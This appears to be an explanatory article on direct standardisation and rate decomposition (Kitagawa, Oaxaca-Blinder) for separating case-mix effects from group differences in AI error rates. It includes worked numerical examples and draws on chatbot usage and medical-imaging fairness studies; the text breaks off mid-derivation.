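# Direct standardisation of AI error rates across user groups: separating case mix from group differences

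## Error rates by user group and the mix of tasks behind them

Disaggregated evaluation means reporting an AI model's performance separately for each group of people who use the model or whom it assesses. Auditors commonly group people by sex, age, race, language or country. They often report an error rate for each group, which is the number of cases the model got wrong divided by the total number of cases from that group. A case is a single piece of the model's work, such as one chatbot request, one X-ray or one face to match against a database. Deciding what counts as wrong is fairly easy for a face match and much harder for a piece of writing.

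A model can do badly for a small group and still have a good average, which is the main reason for breaking the figure down. In police facial recognition, a single accuracy value hides significant differences in error rates between demographic groups, according to *Why Aggregate Accuracy is Inadequate for Evaluating Fairness in Law Enforcement* (2026). The kind of error also matters, because a group with more false positives (matches to the wrong person) faces more wrongful identification, while false negatives (missed matches) make investigations less effective. The same problem applies to leaderboards, the public rankings of language models, which give one average score to users with very different needs. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) proposes letting users break down those rankings for themselves.

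*Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes comparing error rates across user groups as a standard approach to detecting unfair bias, in which the evaluator flags any significant disparity. The obstacle is usually getting demographic data, since computing an error rate by race requires knowing or estimating each person's race.

The difference between two groups' overall error rates, with no adjustment of any kind, is the crude gap. Some recent comparisons of this unadjusted sort:

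- Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026), in *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, found that GPT-5.2 missed the mean politeness rating of people aged 50 and over by 16.3 percentage points, against an average miss of 7.5 points across three age groups.
- In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026), a model was wrong on 23% of cases in a subgroup of women with support devices and positive predictions, and on 11% in a subgroup of men with a high body mass index.
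- Anthropic (2026), in its January Economic Index report, put the success rate of its Claude models at 67% for users of the Claude.ai app and 49% for requests through the API, the channel by which other companies' software calls the model.

Gaps like these may partly reflect differences in what each group asks the model to do. The two clinical subgroups differ in more than sex, and companies calling Claude through the API send it different work from people typing into an app. But it is easy to read such gaps, like the well-known one between Black and white speakers in speech recognition, as showing that the model is worse for one group because of who they are. In *The Gold in Bias* (2026), for instance, significant differences in false positive and false negative rates between subgroups "directly indicate specific biases". *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) traces unequal performance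 to sparse data, skewed datasets or modelling decisions, all on the developer's side, and does not list the tasks people gave the model.

Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, argue that even the best possible model, fitted to high-quality, representative data, will generally perform differently across groups, because the best achievable performance depends on the mix of cases, which differs between groups. For example, among patients whose true risk of a disease is 5%, a model that estimates the risk exactly and predicts "no disease" is wrong 5% of the time. Among patients whose risk is 50%, it is wrong half the time whatever it predicts. A group with more patients whose risk is near 50% will therefore have a higher error rate, even though the model treats patients with the same risk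 identically.

Pfohl and colleagues analyse this situation as covariate shift, in which the groups differ in the distribution of the recorded features but the outcome depends on those features in the same way for everyone. They still regard disaggregated evaluation as critical, and advise auditors to accompany it with explicit causal assumptions and performance estimates that reweight the cases.

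### Case mix, strata and two kinds of effect

A group's case mix is the distribution of task types, difficulty and conditions among its cases. Conditions include background noise in a recording or the angle of an X-ray. To describe a case mix, an analyst needs task covariates, which are recorded features of each case, such as topic, length or audio quality. Cases with the same values of the chosen covariates form a stratum. If the covariates are topic and length, "short coding requests" is one stratum and "long translation requests" is another.

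A group's overall error rate is an average of its error rates in the separate strata, weighted by how many of its cases fall in each. Write $w_{gs}$ for the share of group $g$'s cases that lie in stratum $s$, and $e_{gs}$ for the group's error rate in that stratum. The overall rate is then

$$R_g = \sum_s w_{gs}\, e_{gs}.$$

For two groups A and B, the crude gap, $R_B - R_A$, can arise because the groups differ in their weights, their error rates within strata, or both. The composition effect is the part of this gap that comes from the groups' different case mixes (the weights). The group effect is the difference in error that remains when both groups have the same case mix.

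The term "group effect" can mislead, because group membership need not cause the difference. People in one group may phrase their requests less clearly, or the strata may be so coarse that one group's cases are harder than the other's within the same stratum. Anthropic's January report gives an example of a coarse category, "debugging", which could mean fixing a small error in one function or reworking an entire codebase.

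Case mix contributes to a crude gap (the composition effect) only if error rates vary between strata and the groups' cases are distributed differently across those strata. For chatbots, there is now decent evidence on both conditions.

### What different users ask for

Chatbots do better at some tasks than at others. In the January report, Anthropic had Claude judge whether each conversation had succeeded. The success rate was 78% for requests about managing personal life and 61% for software development. In the API data, success fell from around 60% on tasks that would take a person less than an hour to roughly 45% on tasks of five hours or more. A model's grading of its own work is imperfect, and Anthropic vouches only for the direction of these measures, not their exact values. But signs of user satisfaction with ChatGPT show a similar pattern. UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages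 Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, a United Nations University summary of a large usage study, reports the lowest ratios of good to bad interactions for technical help and multimedia, and the highest for self-expression.

The study behind that summary, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), is also the best single source on which users ask for which tasks. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues used an automated pipeline to sort a representative sample of consumer conversations by topic, and found that work use was more common among educated users in highly paid professions. According to the detailed results quoted in the economics blog post *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), technical help, which includes programming and data analysis, made up 37% of work messages from people in computer-related jobs, 16% in engineering and science, and only about 8% in all other occupations. Writing made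 up 52% of work messages from people in management and business.

Differences by education and age were smaller. Work accounted for 37% of messages from users without a bachelor's degree and 48% from those with some graduate education. Adjusting for other characteristics roughly halved this difference. The share was about 23% for users under 26 and rose with age.

Auditors are most likely to want a comparison by gender. Users with typically female first names were relatively more likely to send messages about writing and practical guidance, while those with typically male names were relatively more likely to ask for technical help, information and multimedia. Technical help and multimedia are also the topics that satisfy users least, so, other things equal, a crude comparison would make ChatGPT look worse for men even if it served both sexes equally well on every topic. The gender labels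 are guesses from first names, so the true differences in topic could be somewhat larger or smaller than measured.

The differences between women and men apparently persist among people who do the same job. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) linked a survey of about 9,700 users to their sessions and compared women with men after accounting for occupation. The share of women's sessions that took place in Claude Code, the company's programming tool, was 6.3 percentage points lower than men's, and the share in which they handed over a task with little further input was 7.3 points lower. Women were 12% of the sample, and the survey left out infrequent users, so it provides little evidence about women who use chatbots casually.

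The mix of tasks also differs by country. Multimedia requests made up 7.8% of ChatGPT messages worldwide in the second quarter of 2026 but more than one in ten in Brazil and Colombia, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Anthropic reported in 2025 that Brazilian users of Claude turned to it for translation and language learning about six times as much as the global average. So even within one country the case mix depends on the product, and an auditor cannot safely take it from a different chatbot's logs.

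The January report also contains what looks very much like a composition effect across countries. Claude's success rate tended to be lower in countries where users' prompts took more years of education to understand. Anthropic suggests that educated populations may attempt harder tasks, which is plausible, though the country figures alone cannot establish it. Across US states the relationship ran the other way, but it was no longer statistically significant once the analysts controlled for other features of use.

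Case mix also varies with time, experience and the individual user. In Anthropic's June data, personal use rose from around 35% of chat conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. An auditor who sampled one group midweek and another on a Sunday could therefore find a gap in error rates even if the groups were identical. Anthropic (2026) found in March that long-standing Claude users use it for work more than newcomers do and also succeed more often. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied 115 active users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, and found that they differed substantially in topics and writing style.

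This shows that a composition effect is possible and probably common, but not how large it is in any particular comparison, and even its direction can be hard to guess. The 18-point difference between Claude.ai and the API is an example. API customers send more computer and mathematical tasks (52% of their requests, against 36% on Claude.ai), and the success rate for software development is below average, so this part of the mix should lower the API figure. But API tasks are also shorter, and shorter tasks tend to go better. A person working alone would need 1.7 hours for the average API task, compared with 3.1 hours for the average Claude.ai task. Another possible explanation, raised by Anthropic, is that people in the app can clarify and correct over several turns, while the API records contain single exchanges. The two totals alone don't show how much each of these factors contributes.

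### A worked example

In an invented example with two strata, easy and hard requests, two groups of users each send a chatbot 1,000 requests. Easy requests make up 80% of group A's total and 40% of group B's. Gaps are group B's error rate minus group A's, so a positive gap means group B has the higher error rate.

| Requests | A: number | A: errors | A: error rate | B: number | B: errors | B: error rate | Gap (B − A) |
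|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 800 | 40 | 5% | 400 | 24 | 6% | 1 point |
| Hard | 200 | 60 | 30% | 600 | 210 | 35% | 5 points |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 1,000 | 234 | 23.4% | 13.4 points |

The bottom row follows from the formula for $R_g$. The overall rate is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10% for group A and 0.4 × 6% + 0.6 × 35% = 23.4% for group B.

The bottom row shows that the chatbot fails group B more than twice as often as group A, and group B did have 134 more failed requests. But an auditor who published only this row would badly mislead readers about how the chatbot treats similar requests from the two groups. The groups' error rates are 1 percentage point apart on easy requests and 5 points apart on hard ones. No weighted average of 1 and 5 can equal the overall gap of 13.4 points, so the different mix of requests must account for some of it.

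Group B has the higher error rate in both strata, so the mix of tasks doesn't explain the whole gap. The example treats the rates as exact. In a real audit of this size, chance alone could easily produce differences of 1 and 5 points within the strata, but it could hardly produce a crude gap of 13.4 points. The remaining question is how much of that gap comes from the mix of tasks and how much from differences between the groups.

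## Direct standardisation: recomputing each group's error rate at one case mix

Direct standardisation estimates what each group's overall error rate would be if both groups had the same mix of cases. The analyst keeps each group's observed error rate within each stratum but replaces the group's own case mix with a single standard mix. The difference between the two recomputed overall rates is the standardised gap.

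The method comes from the study of death rates, where the strata are age bands. Anderson and Rosenberg (1998), in *Age Standardization of Death Rates*, a report for the US National Center for Health Statistics, date the first use of age-adjusted rates to 1841. In their example, the crude US death rate rose from 852 to 880 per 100,000 people between 1979 and 1995 because the population aged, while the age-adjusted rate fell from 577 to 504.

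### An example from Australian health statistics

Age can distort a comparison between two groups just as it distorts a trend. The Australian Bureau of Statistics' *National Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Health Survey* (2006) surveyed 10,439 Indigenous Australians about their long-term health conditions and compared their answers with those of non-Indigenous Australians from a parallel survey. The table shows the share of each population in each age band and the percentage who reported heart or circulatory disease.

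| Age | Indigenous: share of population | Indigenous: with disease | Non-Indigenous: share of population | Non-Indigenous: with disease |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | 38% | 2% | 19% | 1% |
| 15–24 | 19% | 3% | 14% | 3% |
| 25–34 | 15% | 11% | 14% | 8% |
| 35–44 | 12% | 21% | 15% | 12% |
| 45–54 | 8% | 31% | 14% | 22% |
| 55 and over | 7% | 54% | 23% | 48% |
| All ages | 100% | 12% | 100% | 18% |

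Circulatory disease was more common among Indigenous people than non-Indigenous people in every age band from 25 upwards, and about equally common between 15 and 24. Yet the overall Indigenous rate was lower, at 12% against roughly 18%, because the Indigenous population was much younger, with a median age of 21 against 36, and young people rarely have it. The 18% figure comes from weighting the non-Indigenous rates by the population shares. The lower rates by age in some retellings, such as 42% against 33% at 55 and over, are the survey's figures for high blood pressure alone.

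To remove the effect of age, the Australian Bureau of Statistics applied each group's age-specific rates to the age distribution of Australia's whole 2001 population. At that common age mix, 22% of Indigenous people and 17% of non-Indigenous people would have had circulatory disease, whereas the unadjusted rate was higher for non-Indigenous people.

### The formula and the steps

An audit of an AI model can use the same calculation, with task strata instead of age bands and errors instead of disease. Write $w^*_s$ for the share of the standard mix that lies in stratum $s$. The standardised error rate of group $g$ is

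$$R^*_g = \sum_s w^*_s\, e_{gs}.$$

This is the earlier formula for $R_g$ with one change: the weights no longer depend on the group. The standardised gap is therefore

$$R^*_B - R^*_A = \sum_s w^*_s\,(e_{Bs} - e_{As}),$$

a weighted average of the gaps within the strata, so unlike the crude gap it always lies between the smallest and the largest of them. In practice an auditor would:

1. choose the task covariates and divide the cases into strata;
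2. choose the standard mix, meaning a share for every stratum, with the shares adding up to 1;
3. compute each group's error rate in each stratum;
4. multiply each rate by the standard share of its stratum and add up the results for each group;
5. subtract group A's total from group B's.

In the running example, the two groups together sent 1,200 easy requests and 800 hard ones, so the pooled mix is 60% easy and 40% hard. At that mix, group A's error rate is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 30% = 15%, and group B's is 0.6 × 6% + 0.4 × 35% = 17.6%. The standardised gap is 2.6 percentage points, about a fifth of the crude gap of 13.4 points.

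Group A's rate rose from 10% to 15% because the pooled mix contains a larger share of hard requests than group A sent. No real group of users experienced a failure rate of 15% or 17.6%. Anderson and Rosenberg likewise warn that age-adjusted death rates have no meaning on their own and are useful only for comparisons. An auditor should therefore also publish the crude rates, which show how often the model actually failed each group.

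### Reweighting single cases

Weighting each of the group's cases gives the same standardised error rate without computing stratum rates. A case's weight is its stratum's share of the standard mix divided by that stratum's share of the group's cases, $w^*_s / w_{gs}$. Cases from strata that are rarer in the group than in the standard mix get weights above one, and cases from strata that are more common in the group get weights below one.

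| Requests | A: weight per request | A: weighted errors | B: weight per request | B: weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 | 40 × 0.75 = 30 | 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5 | 24 × 1.5 = 36 |
| Hard | 0.4 / 0.2 = 2 | 60 × 2 = 120 | 0.4 / 0.6 = 0.67 | 210 × 0.67 = 140 |
| All | | 150 | | 176 |

The weights in each group add up to 1,000, so the weighted error rates are 15% and 17.6%, exactly as before. To see why this always works, let $y_i$ be 1 if the model got case $i$ wrong and 0 otherwise, and let $n_g$ be the number of cases in group $g$, of which $n_{gs}$ fall in stratum $s$. Then

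$$\frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \frac{w^*_{s(i)}}{w_{g s(i)}}\, y_i = \sum_s \frac{w^*_s}{w_{gs}} \cdot \frac{n_{gs}}{n_g}\, e_{gs} = \sum_s w^*_s\, e_{gs},$$

because $n_{gs}/n_g$ is just $w_{gs}$ and cancels. The two versions differ only in convenience. With a handful of strata the table of rates is easier to read, while case weights carry over to situations with too many covariates to tabulate, where a classifier can estimate them.

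### No standard mix is the correct one

Nothing in the method says which mix to use. Three obvious candidates give three different gaps in the running example:

| Standard mix | Easy / hard | A: error rate | B: error rate | Gap (B − A) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A's own | 80% / 20% | 10% | 11.8% | 1.8 points |
| Pooled | 60% / 40% | 15% | 17.6% | 2.6 points |
| Group B's own | 40% / 60% | 20% | 23.4% | 3.4 points |

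All three gaps are correct, but each measures something different. At group B's own mix, its users have 34 more failures per 1,000 requests than they would at group A's stratum error rates. This is probably the figure to use if the concern is harm to group B. Group A's mix gives the gap that would appear if group B started sending the kinds of requests group A sends now, which might interest a company that expects the two groups' habits to converge. The pooled mix gives the gap for the mix of requests in the whole audit.

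A drawback of the pooled mix is that it depends on how many cases each group contributed. If group B had sent 9,000 requests instead of 1,000, with the same proportions and error rates, the pooled mix would be 44% easy and the standardised gap would be 3.2 points. An auditor who wants to track a gap over several years or across several models does better with a mix fixed in advance.

The gap changes with the standard case mix because group B's disadvantage is larger on hard requests (5 points) than on easy ones (1 point). If the disadvantage were the same in both strata, every standard mix would give the same gap. If group B did better on one kind of request and worse on the other, the choice of mix could even change which group has the higher standardised error rate.

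US death rates show how much a change of standard can matter. From 1943 the National Center for Health Statistics adjusted its figures to the age distribution of 1940. Other federal agencies used different standards, which confused the public. Starting with deaths in 1999, the centre moved to the projected population of 2000, in which the share of people aged 65 and over was nearly twice as large. Anderson and Rosenberg recomputed older figures on the new standard. For the same deaths in 1995, the rate was 503.9 per 100,000 on the old standard and 918.5 on the new one. The decline since 1979 shrank from 12.6% to 9.2%, because death rates had fallen less among older people, who have more weight in the new standard. The death rate of Black Americans was 1.6 times that of white Americans on the old standard but 1.4 times on the new one, because the relative difference is smaller at older ages.

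Anderson and Rosenberg conclude that no "correct" standard exists. The main guidance they find in the statistical literature is that the standard should not look abnormal compared with the populations under study. For a chatbot audit, this would rule out, say, a mix of 95% hard requests when hard requests make up no more than 60% of either group's total.

A single standardised rate can also hide opposite trends in different strata. Between 1979 and 1995 the US cancer death rate fell by a third among people under 25 and rose by 15% among those aged 65 and over, while the age-adjusted rate barely moved. The Australian Bureau of Statistics treats such differences between strata as a reason not to standardise. It checked whether each condition varied with age in a broadly similar way in the Indigenous and non-Indigenous populations, and decided not to publish age-standardised rates for ear and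 hearing problems, which affected 10% of Indigenous children and 3% of other children, but 27% of Indigenous people aged 55 and over and 30% of other people that age. An AI auditor can still publish the standardised rate, since it is a valid average, but should publish the stratum rates next to it.

### How precise is a standardised gap?

The stratum error rates come from samples of cases, so the standardised gap has a margin of error. Suppose each request in a stratum fails independently with the same probability. Then the observed rate $e_{gs}$, based on $n_{gs}$ requests, has variance $e_{gs}(1-e_{gs})/n_{gs}$. The standardised rate multiplies each stratum rate by a fixed number $w^*_s$, which multiplies its variance by the square of that number. Strata are separate sets of requests, so their variances add:

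$$\mathrm{Var}(R^*_g) = \sum_s (w^*_s)^2\, \frac{e_{gs}(1-e_{gs})}{n_{gs}}.$$

The groups are separate too, so the variance of the gap is the sum of the variances for A and B, and the standard error is its square root. At the pooled mix, group A's standardised rate has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{0.6^2 \cdot \frac{0.05 \cdot 0.95}{800} + 0.4^2 \cdot \frac{0.30 \cdot 0.70}{200}} \approx 0.0138,$$

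or 1.38 percentage points. The same calculation for group B gives 1.06 points. The gap therefore has a standard error of $\sqrt{1.38^2 + 1.06^2} \approx 1.73$ points, and its 95% confidence interval is 2.6 ± 1.96 × 1.73, or about −0.8 to 6.0 points.

The data are therefore compatible with no difference between the groups at the pooled mix, and with a difference more than twice the estimate. The interval for the crude gap, however, runs from 10.2 to 16.6 points. The auditor can be sure that the chatbot fails group B more often, but not that it does so on comparable requests. An audit with these case mixes would need about 3,500 requests from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true standardised gap of 2.6 points.

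More than half of the variance comes from group A's 200 hard requests, which are a tenth of all the data. Each has a weight of 2, so a chance failure among them counts twice. A standard mix with a larger share of hard requests gives them even more weight. The interval widens to between −1.2 and 8.0 points at group B's mix and narrows to between −0.9 and 4.5 points at group A's.

The calculation treats the pooled mix as fixed, and allowing for uncertainty in the mix would change almost nothing here. It also assumes that requests fail independently, which is more doubtful because a single user may send many similar requests that all fail for the same reason.

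### Sparse and empty strata

Finer strata make the cases within each stratum more alike, which is the purpose of stratifying, but they also leave fewer cases in each. Ten topics, five lengths and four languages make 200 strata, so an audit of 1,000 requests per group would average five requests from each group in each stratum.

Small strata make the estimate noisy and the variance formula unreliable. If group A had sent only ten hard requests and the chatbot had got all ten right, the formula would put that stratum's standard error at zero, even though a chatbot with a true error rate of 25% would get all ten right about 6% of the time. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes, for each group size, how extreme a group's share of unfavourable predictions must be before a test can detect unfair treatment, and notes that with only a few cases even the most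 pronounced disparity may be undetectable. A common precaution is to set a minimum group size. *KAISEN* (2026), an audit procedure for clinical risk models, flags groups below such a minimum instead of testing them, and warns that an imprecise estimate is not evidence that no disparity exists.

An empty stratum is a more basic problem, because if group A has no cases in a stratum, $e_{As}$ is undefined whatever the weights. The usual remedy is to give weight only to strata in which both groups have cases (the region of overlap). *Fairness Evaluation for Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026), which deals with AI-generated medical images, defines standardised error this way, taking the common distribution only over values that occur in both groups.

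Dropping strata leaves fewer cases in the comparison. If group A had sent no hard requests, the auditor could compare the groups only on easy ones. The gap would be 1 point, but the comparison would leave out 60% of group B's requests and nine-tenths of its errors. An auditor who drops strata should therefore report what share of each group's cases remains.

Merging small strata into larger ones avoids discarding cases, but it lets differences in case mix affect the comparison again. In the running example, merging the only two strata would restore the full crude gap of 13.4 points. A statistical model can instead use information from neighbouring strata, but this requires trusting the model where data are sparse.

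### Gaps that sampling alone produces

Even if the chatbot treated both groups identically within each stratum, audits the size of the running example would show a standardised gap with an average size of about 1.4 points, in either direction, which is more than half of the 2.6 points observed. *What Makes a Fairness Gap Actionable?* (2026) describes a fairness gap as a random variable and cites earlier work in which ordinary sampling fluctuation reversed an audit's conclusion.

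Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *FRAME*, measured how large such chance gaps are in medical imaging. Researchers in that field usually report the performance of the best-served group minus that of the worst-served. This difference cannot be negative, so random variation always pushes it upwards, and it grows when any group is small. For each reported difference, the team simulated 2,000 models that performed equally well for every group, with the same number of cases per group as in the real data. They then used the typical difference among these simulated models, instead of zero, as the benchmark.

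They applied this to ten image models and 13 findings in about 126,000 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random X-ray with the finding than to a random one without it. Across the 130 combinations of model and finding, the median difference between race groups was 0.082, and a fair model would show a median difference of 0.034 by chance. Chance accounted for a median of 41% of the race difference and 22% of the difference between age groups, which were larger. For one rare finding, the smallest race group had only 20 positive cases, and a fair model would show a larger difference (0.083) than the real models did (0.077).

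The team then checked 89 differences from nine published studies. For the 53 differences in error rates, chance accounted for a median of 25% of the reported value, and 40 were larger than chance could readily explain. For the 36 differences in AUROC, the median was 70%, and only one was larger than chance could readily explain. The result therefore doesn't justify dismissing all reported gaps. The most cited gap, in underdiagnosis between groups defined by race and sex, was 12.2 percentage points, whereas a fair model would show about 1.7.

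In a later version of the paper, Lotfinia and colleagues also compared groups within strata, which bears more directly on standardisation. When they pooled patients from different hospitals, the race difference in AUROC was statistically significant in 40 of 117 models. It was not significant in any model within either of the two hospitals that recorded race. The race groups came from the hospitals in different proportions, so the pooled difference was probably in part a composition effect. But the samples within each hospital are also smaller. At one hospital, a difference typically had to reach 0.082 to be significant, and the median observed difference was 0.060, so the lack of significant differences does not prove that the groups fared equally.

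Their comparison of patients with different health insurance shows the same trade-off more clearly. When they stratified by hospital, the median difference in error rates was 8.9 points, against 2.0 points expected by chance. When they also stratified by age, the difference fell to 6.3 points, but the difference expected by chance rose to 5.4, and most of the insurance differences were no longer significant. Age seems to explain some of the gap, but much of the loss of significance came from lower precision.

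The later version also tested the independence assumption by shuffling race labels among patients, so that any remaining difference was due to chance. A sound test should then find a significant difference about 5% of the time. For false positive rates, a test that treated every X-ray as independent found one 52% of the time, because many patients had several X-rays. Resampling whole patients reduced this to 5%. Chatbot logs similarly contain multiple requests from the same user, so an auditor should resample whole users. The interval of −0.8 to 6.0 points is probably too narrow if a few heavy users sent most of the requests.

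### Indirect standardisation

Indirect standardisation is meant for groups whose case mix and total errors are known, but whose stratum error rates are unknown or based on too few cases to trust. The auditor applies a reference group's stratum error rates to the other group's own cases to get an expected number of errors, then compares this with the number that occurred.

With group A as the reference, group B's expected errors are 400 × 5% + 600 × 30% = 200. The chatbot made 234 errors on group B's requests, so the ratio of observed to expected errors is 234 / 200 = 1.17, or 17% more errors than at group A's rates. The difference of 34 errors per 1,000 requests equals the 3.4-point gap from direct standardisation at group B's mix, so the two methods agree when B's mix is the standard.

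For deaths, epidemiologists call this quantity a standardised mortality ratio. *Notes on the data*, from the Australian public health data unit PHIDU, describes its use for Aboriginal deaths from circulatory disease before age 75, where a small area may have very few deaths in each age band.

Analysts in such studies often use a whole national population as the reference and treat its rates as exact. This is risky in an AI audit, where the reference group may be no larger than the group under study. Treating group A's rates as exact would give a 95% interval for the ratio of 1.05 to 1.29, and the auditor would report a real difference. But group A's error rate on hard requests comes from only 200 cases, and allowing for that widens the interval to roughly 0.94 to 1.46, which includes 1.

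Another limitation appears with more than two groups. Suppose groups C and D each send 1,000 requests, and the chatbot's error rates are the same for both groups, at 10% on easy requests and 30% on hard ones. Group C sends 90% easy requests and group D sends 10%.

| Group | Easy / hard | Observed errors | Expected at A's rates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 900 / 100 | 90 + 30 = 120 | 45 + 30 = 75 | 1.60 |
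| D | 100 / 900 | 10 + 270 = 280 | 5 + 270 = 275 | 1.02 |

Group C appears much worse off than group D, though both groups have the same error rate for each kind of request. This happens because each ratio is weighted by the group's own case mix. Both groups have twice group A's error rate on easy requests and the same rate as A on hard ones, but C's ratio mostly reflects easy requests and D's mostly reflects hard ones. Each ratio is a fair comparison with group A, but an auditor cannot use the ratios to rank C against D. Direct standardisation at the pooled mix of the running example gives both groups an error rate of 18%.

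The ratios are safe to compare only if each group's error rate is the same multiple of the reference group's rate in every stratum. Group B nearly meets this condition. Its error rate is 1.2 times group A's on easy requests and 1.17 times on hard ones, so its ratio would hardly change with a different mix. But an auditor needs the stratum error rates to check this, and an auditor who has reliable ones can usually standardise directly.

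## Kitagawa and Oaxaca-Blinder: splitting an error gap into parts

Direct standardisation gives the gap between two groups at one case mix. Auditors often want to know how much of the crude gap comes from differences in case mix. In the running example, the crude gap is 13.4 points and the standardised gap at the pooled mix is 2.6 points, which suggests that the other 10.8 points arise because group B sends more hard requests. Decomposition methods divide a crude gap into parts that add up to it exactly. They differ mainly in how they treat the part that depends on case mix and error rates together.

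### Kitagawa's averaged weights

Evelyn Kitagawa, a sociologist and demographer, published the first general formula in 1955, in *Components of a Difference Between Two Rates*. According to *Rate decomposition for aggregate data using Das Gupta's method* (Li, 2017), its original application was to job mobility in two cities, whose workers differed in migrant status and in how long they had been in the labour force.

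Each stratum adds $w_{gs}e_{gs}$ to a group's overall error rate, the group's share of cases in the stratum times its error rate there. The difference between the two groups' contributions can be written as

$$w_{Bs}e_{Bs} - w_{As}e_{As} = (w_{Bs}-w_{As})\,\frac{e_{As}+e_{Bs}}{2} + \frac{w_{As}+w_{Bs}}{2}\,(e_{Bs}-e_{As}).$$

Multiplying out the right-hand side confirms this, because the mixed terms $w_{Bs}e_{As}$ and $w_{As}e_{Bs}$ cancel. Adding up over the strata gives Kitagawa's split:

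$$R_B - R_A = \underbrace{\sum_s (w_{Bs}-w_{As})\,\frac{e_{As}+e_{Bs}}{2}}_{\text{composition effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \frac{w_{As}+w_{Bs}}{2}\,(e_{Bs}-e_{As})}_{\text{group effect}}.$$

We calculate the composition effect by changing only the mix, with the error rates held at the average of the two groups, and the group effect by changing only the error rates, with the mix held at the average of the two groups.

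In the running example, the error rates averaged across the two groups are 5.5% on easy requests and 32.5% on hard ones. Group B's share of easy requests is 40 points lower than group A's, and its share of hard requests is 40 points higher, so the composition effect is −0.4 × 5.5 + 0.4 × 32.5 = 10.8 points. The average mix is 60% easy and 40% hard, and group B's error rate is 1 point higher on easy requests and 5 points higher on hard ones, so the group effect is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 points. By this formula, the mix of requests accounts for about four-fifths of the crude gap.

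The group effect is the error gap standardised to the average of the two groups' case mixes. In this example, that average equals the pooled mix only because both groups sent the same number of requests.

Li applies Kitagawa's formula to survey data on whether women want more children. Among women with one child, 72.1% wanted more, compared with 11.5% of women with four or more. The women with one child were also much younger, and younger women more often want another child. The formula splits the 60.6-point gap into 23.1 points from the difference in age and 37.5 points from different wishes at the same age.

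The formula needs only the shares and the rates, not the individual records. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, point out that this helps when privacy prevents an organisation from sharing its data. For example, a chatbot company could publish each group's share of requests and error rate by stratum, and outsiders could decompose the gap without seeing any conversations.

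### The interaction between mix and error rates

Averaging hides a choice, which becomes visible if the analyst starts from group A and changes one thing at a time. Write $\Delta w_s = w_{Bs}-w_{As}$ and $\Delta e_s = e_{Bs}-e_{As}$. Substituting $w_{As}+\Delta w_s$ and $e_{As}+\Delta e_s$ for group B's share and error rate, multiplying out and subtracting group A's total leaves three terms:

$$R_B - R_A = \underbrace{\sum_s \Delta w_s\, e_{As}}_{\text{composition}} + \underbrace{\sum_s w_{As}\,\Delta e_s}_{\text{group effect}} + \underbrace{\sum_s \Delta w_s\,\Delta e_s}_{\text{interaction}}.$$

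Kitagawa also developed a three-part version of this kind. In the running example:

- Giving group A the mix of group B, at A's own error rates, would raise its overall error rate from 10% to 20%. The composition effect is 10.0 points.
- Giving group A the error rates of group B, at A's own mix, would raise it from 10% to 11.8%. The group effect is 1.8 points.
- Making both changes raises it to 23.4%, which is 1.6 points more than the two separate increases would produce. This is the interaction.

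The interaction arises because group B sends more of the requests on which its disadvantage is larger. Its share of hard requests is 40 points higher than group A's, and its disadvantage is 4 points larger on hard requests than on easy ones, so the interaction is 0.4 × 4 = 1.6 points. It would be zero if the groups had the same mix or if the disadvantage were the same on every kind of request. The interaction isn't a third cause of error, and the data don't determine whether it belongs to the mix or to the error rates.

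Starting from group B instead gives a composition effect of 11.6 points, a group effect of 3.4 and an interaction of −1.6. Kitagawa's averages are equivalent to splitting the interaction equally between the two effects, which gives 10.0 + 0.8 = 10.8 for composition and 1.8 + 0.8 = 2.6 for group.

An interaction of 1.6 points hardly matters in a gap of 13.4, but in Li's survey data the interaction is 18.8 points out of 60.6. Age accounts for 13.7 points of that gap if the analyst uses the wishes of women with four or more children at each age, and 32.5 points using those of women with one child. Saying that "age explains 38% of the gap" therefore gives only the midpoint of a range from 23% to 54%.

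### Oaxaca and Blinder's regressions

Two economists published a regression version in 1973, apparently without knowing Kitagawa's work. Oaxaca (1973), in *Male-Female Wage Differentials in Urban Labor Markets*, studied why women in full-time, year-round jobs earned less than men, aiming to estimate "the average extent of discrimination against female workers in the United States". Blinder (1973) analysed the wage gaps between white and Black men and between white men and white women, using two kinds of wage equation. Structural equations can include factors that are themselves outcomes, such as schooling, while reduced-form equations replace those outcomes with the factors behind them. The two kinds had very different implications for both gaps. Combining them, Blinder attributed 70% of the race gap and 100% of the sex gap to "discrimination of various sorts".

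Wages depend on many characteristics, some of them continuous, such as years of experience. A table of strata would be impractical, so both economists used linear regression. In an AI audit the outcome is again $y_i$, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, and $x_i$ is the list of the case's covariates. The analyst fits a separate regression for each group,

$$y_i = \alpha_g + x_i^\top \beta_g + \text{residual}.$$

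Ordinary least squares, the standard fitting method, chooses an intercept $\alpha_g$ that makes the residuals average zero. The group's overall error rate is therefore exactly the fitted value at its average covariates $\bar{x}_g$, so $R_g = \alpha_g + \bar{x}_g^\top\beta_g$. Subtracting group A's equation from group B's, then adding and subtracting $\bar{x}_B^\top\beta_A$, gives

$$R_B - R_A = \underbrace{(\bar{x}_B-\bar{x}_A)^\top\beta_A}_{\text{explained}} + \underbrace{(\alpha_B-\alpha_A)+\bar{x}_B^\top(\beta_B-\beta_A)}_{\text{unexplained}}.$$

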